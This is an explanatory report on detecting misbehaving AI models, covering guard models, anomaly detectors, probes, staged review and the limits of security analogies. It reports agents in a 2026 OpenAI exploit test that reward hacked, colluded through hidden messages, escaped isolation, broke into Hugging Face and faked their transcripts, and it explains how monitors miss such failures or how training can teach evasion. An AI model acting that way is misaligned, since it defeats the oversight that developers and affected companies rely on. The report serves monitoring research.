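When they used both anomaly detectors, they put the two scores on the same scale and averaged them to get the anomaly score. They chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar failures, so the unfamiliar ones didn't influence the choice. They set every threshold to flag 1% of the safe conversations of the familiar kind.

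### What the combination caught and missed

These are the detection rates for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
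| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The study's main result is this rise in the average from 39% to about 45%, but that average includes the familiar failures. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, detection rose from 31% to 39%, so the combination still missed 61%.

Insecure code and the two kinds of dishonesty about tools account for about 70% of those misses, if each kind counts equally. On the other four kinds, the combination raised detection from 54% to 68%. With only the Mahalanobis detector added, the guard model caught 8.5% of hidden tool use, 2.7% of lies about tools and 1.8% of insecure code, and adding perplexity lowered all three rates. The Mahalanobis detector gave a larger relative improvement on these three than on the other failures. When the researchers plotted the activations of another guard model,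 these three lay far from the line along which most familiar conversations fell. But the guard model alone had caught so few of them that most still went undetected.

Loosening the guard model's threshold from a 1% to a 2% false-alarm rate raised its average detection rate to 44.1% on its own, almost as much as adding both anomaly detectors did. Adding anomaly detectors also helped less at a stricter threshold. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the guard model alone caught 33.7%, and the combinations caught 34.9% to 36.0%.

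In the Qwen2.5 family, adding both anomaly detectors to a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters worked about as well as using a guard model more than 20 times the size. The small combination averaged 36.7%, and the larger guard model alone averaged 36.0%. The combination was much better at detecting scheming but worse at detecting controlling behaviour. In the Gemma family, the smallest combination did worse than the largest guard model alone, averaging 34.8% against 40.4%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model with unsuitable settings, which would make its guard model weaker than it could be.

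A longer list helped more than the anomaly detectors. The researchers trained new guard models on the original data plus six of the seven unfamiliar failures, and tested each on the seventh. On Gemma 2 9B, these guard models caught an average of 52% of the failures they hadn't trained on, compared with 39% for the original guard model with both anomaly detectors. Some of the improvement came from similarities between the test sets, since training on one kind of dishonesty about tools helps a guard model catch the other. On jailbreaks, flattery and controlling behaviour, the anomaly detectors did slightly better than the longer list. Neither approach caught more than 2% of insecure code.

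The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar conversations. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the full combination flagged 97.8%. If 1% of a company's harmless traffic were this unfamiliar, its overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 2%.

Once the researchers knew about this problem, they easily reduced it by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined normal for the Mahalanobis detector. The share of Swahili conversations that the detector and the guard model flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average detection did not change. Developers can do the same for each novelty that reviewers confirm is harmless.

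### Three ways to combine two detectors

The simplest rules raise an alarm if either detector fires, or only if both do. Suppose a guard model has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, while an anomaly detector has rates of 40% and 2%. If their results are independent, the "either" rule gives:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.40) = 76%

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) = 2.98%

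The "both" rule multiplies the rates directly:

detection rate = 0.60 × 0.40 = 24%

false-alarm rate = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%

These calculations assume independence twice, once among the failures and once among the harmless cases. Without that assumption, the results could lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either fires | 60–100% | 2–3% |
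| Alarm only if both fire | 0–40% | 0–1% |

Assuming independence has little effect on the false-alarm rate under the "either" rule but a large effect under the "both" rule. If every harmless case that sets off the guard model also sets off the anomaly detector, the false-alarm rate under the "both" rule is 1%, 50 times the rate under independence. This could happen if, for example, both detectors react to harmless questions about poisons.

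A weighted score can also flag a response that falls just below both detectors' thresholds. Suppose both detectors give scores on the same scale and each fires above 3. If a response scores 2.5 on each, neither detector fires, but the average of 2.5 would exceed a combined threshold of 2. A response that scores 3.5 on one detector and 0 on the other averages 1.75, so it would pass under the weighted score even though the "either" rule would flag it. Whether both error rates improve depends on the weights, the threshold and how the two scores are related. Developers can hold the false-alarm rate fixed, as in MOOD, and measure whether the detection rate rises.

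Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. In MOOD, an ensemble that took the highest score from five guard models averaged only 37.1%, slightly worse than one guard model, because the five scores were so similar. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested ways to block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two separate language-model classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly than a probe and one classifier did. Averaging the probe's score with one classifier's also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe and the classifiers had learned from the same kind of data, so their rankings probably differed because the probe used the protected model's activations while the classifiers read the text.

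### False alarms in use and before release

As an illustration, suppose a model gives 10 million responses a day, of which 10 are bad. A monitor has a detection rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

real alarms = 10 × 0.45 = 4.5

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The developers get 4 or 5 real alarms a day among about 10,000 false ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 2,200 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, they need about 208 full-time reviewers. Even these figures are too favourable to the monitor, because the 45% comes from MOOD's results at a 1% false-alarm rate, and a stricter threshold would catch less. MOOD is also too small to measure performance well at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It contains 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so the threshold would depend on the two or so that scored highest.

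Suppose instead that the developers check the model before release. They compare one million of its features with those of an earlier model and flag the 0.1% that differ most. Examining these 1,000 features at ten minutes each would take one person about 21 working days, though ten minutes may be too little to work out what an unfamiliar feature does. These figures are also illustrative and don't measure how well such a comparison works.

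About the same share of cases is flagged in both examples, but the cases are responses in one and features in the other. The number of responses grows with the number of users, and new alarms come in every day. The number of features depends on the dictionary, and developers need to examine the flagged ones only once per release. One harmful feature might contribute to thousands of bad responses, so finding it could be much more useful than catching any one of them. But the comparison misses any failure that has no feature in the dictionary.

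The unit also changes what counts as a miss. If the 10 bad responses all come from the same hidden fault, the developers may need to catch only one to discover it. If a monitor has a 45% chance of catching each response independently, it has a 99.7% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.55¹⁰). But responses with the same fault probably resemble one another, so a monitor that misses one is likely to miss the rest. The MOOD combination detected insecure code only 0.6% of the time, so if that is the fault, the chance of catching at least one of the 10 responses is about 6%, even if the results are independent.

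### Passing suspicious cases to a costlier detector

Few developers would ask people to examine 10,000 alarms a day if another model could eliminate most of them. Developers could run a language model on every response, but this can be expensive. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), most of the cost comes from the tokens the monitor reads and writes. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after every message, it reads the equivalent of 5,050 messages in a conversation of 100 messages of equal length. Having the monitor reason in writing before its verdict can multiply its output by 10 to 100.

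In staged review, a detector that needs little computation examines everything and passes only some cases to a detector that needs more. False alarms at the first stage then use computing time rather than a reviewer's attention, so developers can set a loose threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested probes for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe caught substantially more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be too high if each alarm blocked a user, but they might be acceptable in a first filter. With 10 million responses a day, a 20% rate would still send 2 million to the second stage.

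Anthropic's system passed on far fewer requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. A linear probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a language-model classifier. The system then combined their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and would have refused 0.05% of all requests. It needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier system that ran a classifier on everything. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious weakness.

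Staged review is a version of the "both" rule with a loose threshold on the first detector, since the second examines only the cases that the first forwards. If the first stage forwards 95% of bad cases and the second catches 80% of those, the system catches 76% of all bad cases.

Developers can also let the cheap detector decide the clear cases, both harmless and harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger model. One such combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses.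 The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the larger model increased the error.

Which cases a probe should pass to a more compute-intensive detector depends on how common bad cases are. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two detectors' scores. This worked in their tests, where half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two groups. If only one response in a million is bad, the median response is harmless, and the same rule would waste the second detector on harmless responses.

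Staging can also happen inside a single probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear score and add more complicated terms only if the result is ambiguous. In *StepShield* (2026), a first stage of fixed text patterns settled 74.2% of the steps taken by AI agents and left the rest to a language model. At an assumed price of $0.0003 for each step the language model judges, checking 10 million steps would cost about $770 instead of $3,000. When the share of bad cases rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, so most of the steps it judges are harmless. The first stages in these studies look for kinds of trouble that developers specified, so the results may not carry over to an anomaly detector that sends everything unfamiliar to the next stage.

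Another model can also investigate the remaining alarms, as a junior analyst might. In the example with 10,000 false alarms a day, if this model correctly dismisses 99% of them and keeps 90% of the real ones, people would have about 100 false alarms and 4 real ones to review each day. That would take two or three people instead of 208. But dismissing 99% may be hard, because a detector has already flagged these harmless cases as suspicious. If the model dismisses only 80%, 2,000 false alarms remain.

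OpenAI uses several of these layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes monitor activations, reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read a full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. OpenAI replayed the records of an incident in which its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a separate incident in September 2026, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

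The September incident is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew about the Hugging Face attack when it replayed it. Both results come from OpenAI itself, and fast responses to two real escapes don't show how many harmless episodes the system flags or how many other failures it misses.

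## Where the comparison with computer security holds and where it fails

Several writers have argued that AI developers are repeating the mistakes of computer security. They mostly discuss a model's prompts, responses and training. They say little about its internal activations, so their arguments apply only indirectly to probes and features.

### Lessons that AI writers have drawn from security

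*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le et al., 2025) compares the search for jailbreaks with the search for zero-day exploits. Developers usually respond to a new jailbreak by training the model to refuse it, but similar ones may still work, and writing a new prompt takes much less effort than building a new defence. For example, GPT-4o refused to say which tools a person would need to break into a car when asked in English or in Japanese, but it answered when the Japanese question also asked for a reply in English. The researchers suspect that the safety training covered each language but not a mixture of the two.

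Williams-King and colleagues also note that a model might behave well whenever it detects a test, as malicious programs often do. These programs check for signs that they are running on an analyst's test machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and do nothing harmful if they find them. The researchers recommend designing systems that rule out whole classes of failure, as some programming languages rule out certain memory errors, instead of patching one attack after another.

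The forum essay *Security Mindset*, by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally for over twenty years, is more favourable to lists. The writer tested one organisation's website every year and kept finding the same weakness, because its programmers blocked each attack he reported without fixing the underlying fault. He concludes that people should list bad behaviour even though such lists cover only what has already been seen. The software industry needed many examples of this weakness before it understood the proper fix, and a long list of AI failures might lead to a similar discovery.

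A follow-up essay discusses which "trigger signatures" should set off an alarm about dangerous AI development. It recommends using several kinds of signal, as some smoke alarms do, and deciding in advance how people should respond. It also warns that smoke alarms rarely have to detect a fire that someone is trying to hide.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these comparisons, because defenders on both sides had detectors running. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It gave tasks from a test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another.

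According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and began leaving one another messages in a shared service meant only to supply software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems.

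The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved any agent's score.

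Much of this behaviour was already known. Researchers have known for years about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The intrusion also followed a familiar course, with stolen credentials giving access to one system after another. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, rather than its techniques. The security company Elastic says its existing rules already look for such behaviour. However, Elastic sells those rules and made the claim after the attack, so this is weak evidence that they would have stopped it.

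OpenAI calls this the first known case of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack as a group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A detector designed to find an agent that cheats to raise its own score might miss one that sacrifices its score to help the group.

Both companies noticed something, but at different times:

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
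|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the alarm in July did not realise how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after the shared service failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it, and let testing resume on 7 July |
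| By 16 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection flagged the break-in | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

Although OpenAI noticed the behaviour first, Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

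Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says that the connection between several signals revealed the attack. This is a success for anomaly detection, but the company gives no false-alarm rate, and the agents had been moving through its systems over a weekend.

The alarm in OpenAI's June incident was correct and staff investigated it, so a missed detection was not the main problem. The agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking may have looked harmless. None of the alarms in the table came from a check of activations, so the incident doesn't show whether such a check would have done better.

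### Concepts are broader than byte patterns

A listed concept should be harder to evade than an exact virus signature, because a probe trained on varied examples can detect lies in unfamiliar styles. In the Hugging Face case, a single concept such as "breaking the rules of the task" would cover the secret messages, the escape and the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, so a probe for this concept might have had something to detect.

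But an agent that thinks "this is outside my task, so I won't do it" may activate the same concept. The probe would then flag an agent that is behaving well. To separate the two cases, developers might need to combine the probe with a record of what the agent did next.

Harm can also arise from steps that involve no worrying concept. The first message on the board in May asked whether anyone had a missing file. OpenAI found that similar exchanges often began when one agent left a note, usually as a reminder to itself, and another agent found it. Writing a reminder, reading a file and helping another agent are all normal for agents trained to work together. Checking each step or each agent separately could miss the point at which the exchange became a way round OpenAI's restrictions. Security analysts have the same difficulty with attacks that use legitimate tools.

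A probe therefore has more in common with a rule about behaviour than with a list of byte patterns.

### Where the examples come from

Antivirus companies build their lists from malicious programs that people have used. AI developers also have plenty of training examples, such as MOOD's conversations, but researchers produced most of them on purpose. Failures that nobody staged are scarce, and *Security Mindset* predicts that researchers may not see several real examples of each kind.

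A staged failure may differ inside the model from a real one, as Cooney and colleagues' results on instructed and trained lies suggest.

The Hugging Face incident provided many unstaged examples at once. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. But about 95% of the agents were instances of the same experimental model, nearly all were working on the same test, and they copied one another's ideas. For training a detector, the transcripts are therefore closer to one large example than to 1,300 independent ones. A probe could do very well on held-out transcripts from this set and still fail on the next incident.

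Developers can search their own records for more examples. After the attack, OpenAI used language models to search millions of past runs and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the experimental model. Antivirus companies can search old files in a similar way, but they have no record of attackers practising.

The same discovery is a problem for anomaly detection, which needs examples of good behaviour instead. If OpenAI had used its training runs from May and June to define normal processing, the detector might have learned to accept secret messages, because some agents were already exchanging them. Forrest and colleagues could build a clean profile of sendmail by sending it test messages on a computer they controlled, but developers who record a model while it learns can't assume that everything it learns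 is harmless.

### Opponents without malice

A model with an accidental fault, such as a tendency to write insecure code, has no reason to adapt to a detector as a malware author does. If the model has no information about the detector and no goal that the detector obstructs, the detection rate that developers measure in tests may stay accurate longer than it would against a human attacker.

The Hugging Face agents were somewhere between these two kinds of opponent. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined were clearly interested in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. They discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and didn't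 seem interested in altering that reasoning.

An agent may therefore evade a check because it wants something and believes that the check stands in the way, even if it isn't hostile to the people who run the check. In this case the belief was false, but it still led agents to develop tools for falsifying records. Agents could later use these tools to get past a check that does exist.

It is unclear how far the tampering succeeded. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though all were small tests and easy to spot. The two accounts may refer to different records, and the investigators could have missed subtler fakes.

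Developers can also accidentally train a model to evade a check. Suppose a model has ten equally common ways of cheating, and a probe detects nine of them. The developers penalise the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, and training eliminates those nine. Cheating has fallen by 90%, but the probe detects none of what is left. If the tenth way still earns a reward, the model may start to use it more often. The effect is the same as when a malware author keeps revising a virus to evade detection, even though neither the model nor its developers meant to defeat the probe.

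This is a reason to keep some detectors out of training, as Anthropic proposed in its sketch of a safety case. OpenAI now plans to penalise misaligned behaviour across more of its training and to monitor models' reasoning throughout. An alarm from the monitor, or the lack of one, will be more informative if the monitor doesn't also determine the penalties. Even then, the monitor is only partly separate from training if developers keep changing the training until the alarms stop.

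### When nobody can repair the first miss

Signature databases improve because the first victims of an attack provide a sample that helps protect everyone else. Many AI failures can be repaired in the same way. If a model lies about a playlist or writes a program with a security hole, its developers can investigate, add a probe and retrain or withdraw the model. Hugging Face could also recover from the break-in. It replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts. OpenAI shut down the experimental model and began monitoring many more of its internal tests.

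Learning from losses doesn't help if the first loss is permanent. Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each of ten new kinds of failure the first time it occurs. If the failures are repairable, the developers will miss one on average and can then add it to the list of known failures. But if any miss would be irreparable, they need to catch all ten, and the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the chances are independent.

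*Security Mindset* goes much further and claims that the first real failure of a powerful AI system has a high chance of killing everyone. The writer admits that he can't describe the chain of events that would lead to this and is relying on intuition from his work on software. That experience supports his view that complicated systems contain undiscovered faults, but it doesn't establish how likely one of those faults is to be fatal.

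Williams-King and colleagues argue that developers of systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods, which use mathematics to guarantee that software has certain properties. They cite NASA, which spends about $30 million a year on one program of 400,000 lines and keeps it to about 0.01 faults per 1,000 lines, or about four in total. At the rates they give for average professional software, a program of that size would have 6,000 to 20,000 faults. They acknowledge that software problems have still caused space missions to fail.

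A monitor that learns from its mistakes could still prevent an irreparable failure if smaller failures of the same kind come first. Smaller failures did come first in the Hugging Face case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI now calls the whole incident a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, but the agents gave many warnings partly because they weren't trying to hide from people, and a model that was waiting for its best opportunity might give none.

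### Investigating an alarm

AI developers can copy a model and watch what it does in a slightly different situation, which a security analyst can't do with an intruder suspected of stealing an administrator's password. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models would break into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. When OpenAI added the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level. These experiments were preliminary, but they help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its surroundings, which is seldom possible with a human attacker.

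Developers can also recompute a model's activations by rerunning it on a transcript. A reviewer investigating an alarm about an answer could then test other probes on it, change a detail in the prompt, or switch off a feature and see whether the answer changes. This could greatly reduce the work a false alarm creates, so developers could set a looser threshold.

The advantage is smaller when many agents act together. Rerunning one of the 1,200 agents by itself would not recreate the messages it received from the others. Some transcripts were incomplete, and in others the agent faked the record of which commands it ran. Recomputed activations could show how the model processed the text in such a transcript, but not what happened on the computer.

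Large investigations can be expensive too. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing, roughly $300 per transcript, to analyse the messages and transcripts. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

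Access also depends on who is investigating. The three outsiders couldn't question the experimental model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it and could examine only the traces left behind. Commercial language models refused to analyse the traces because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers. That model helped it do in hours what would usually have taken days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions.

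False alarms would probably be less of a burden for a developer checking a single model before release than they have been in computer security. The security record is a better guide for a company attacked by somebody else's model, because that company has little more to work with than any other victim.

### Listing what a model may do

Developers could list good behaviour and block everything else, instead of listing bad behaviour. Security teams do this with lists of approved programs and with specifications of what a program should do. This approach is appealing for AI because nobody would have to predict how a model might fail.

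Such a list is almost impossible to write for a general-purpose model. People ask it to draft wedding speeches, find errors in tax returns and invent languages for novels, often in combinations that nobody has tried before. A list of permitted topics would either block many harmless requests or be broad enough to allow harmful answers. A list of permitted features inside the model would have a similar problem, since a new but harmless request might activate features in an unfamiliar combination.

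Good behaviour is also hard to define precisely. Williams-King and colleagues concede that the guarantees people most want from an AI system involve things that are difficult to formalise, such as human intentions. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut. Copying a solution from an earlier version of a program may be cheating in a test but good practice at work.

Developers can more easily list what a model may access than what it may think or write. Since the attack, OpenAI has been restricting its research systems to a short list of approved network destinations. This restriction applies whatever the agent's reasons are, and it needs no examples of past attacks. But the agents were also restricted before the attack, and they escaped through the package service, one of the few things they were allowed to use. They set up their first message board without exploiting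 a weakness, because OpenAI had given them a shared password to the service.

Each permission therefore needs its own limits, and permissions can interact. If an agent may use 20 tools in any order, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions. Developers can review the 20 tools, but not every sequence. *Security Mindset* reports lasting fixes for about 80% of the kinds of weakness in web applications, often made by removing an ability that programmers didn't need. It expresses doubt that most AI researchers would accept similar limits on their work.

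Narrow tasks are much easier to check. Suppose a company uses a model only to extract the supplier, date and amount from invoices. The model needs no internet access or tools. Ordinary software can reject any output that isn't a known supplier, a valid date and a number, and can check that the amount equals the sum of the items on the invoice. An output containing a paragraph of instructions to another agent would be rejected, even if nobody had thought of that risk. The model's internal processing might also vary little enough for an anomaly detector to learn most of what is normal, as happened with sendmail, although the company would have to test this.

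An agent that repairs software falls between these extremes. Its developers can restrict it to editing one folder and running a fixed set of tests. They may even be able to prove that its program never writes to other folders. But they also want it to write code that nobody has written before, and they can't tell from any list of permitted actions whether that code contains a security hole.
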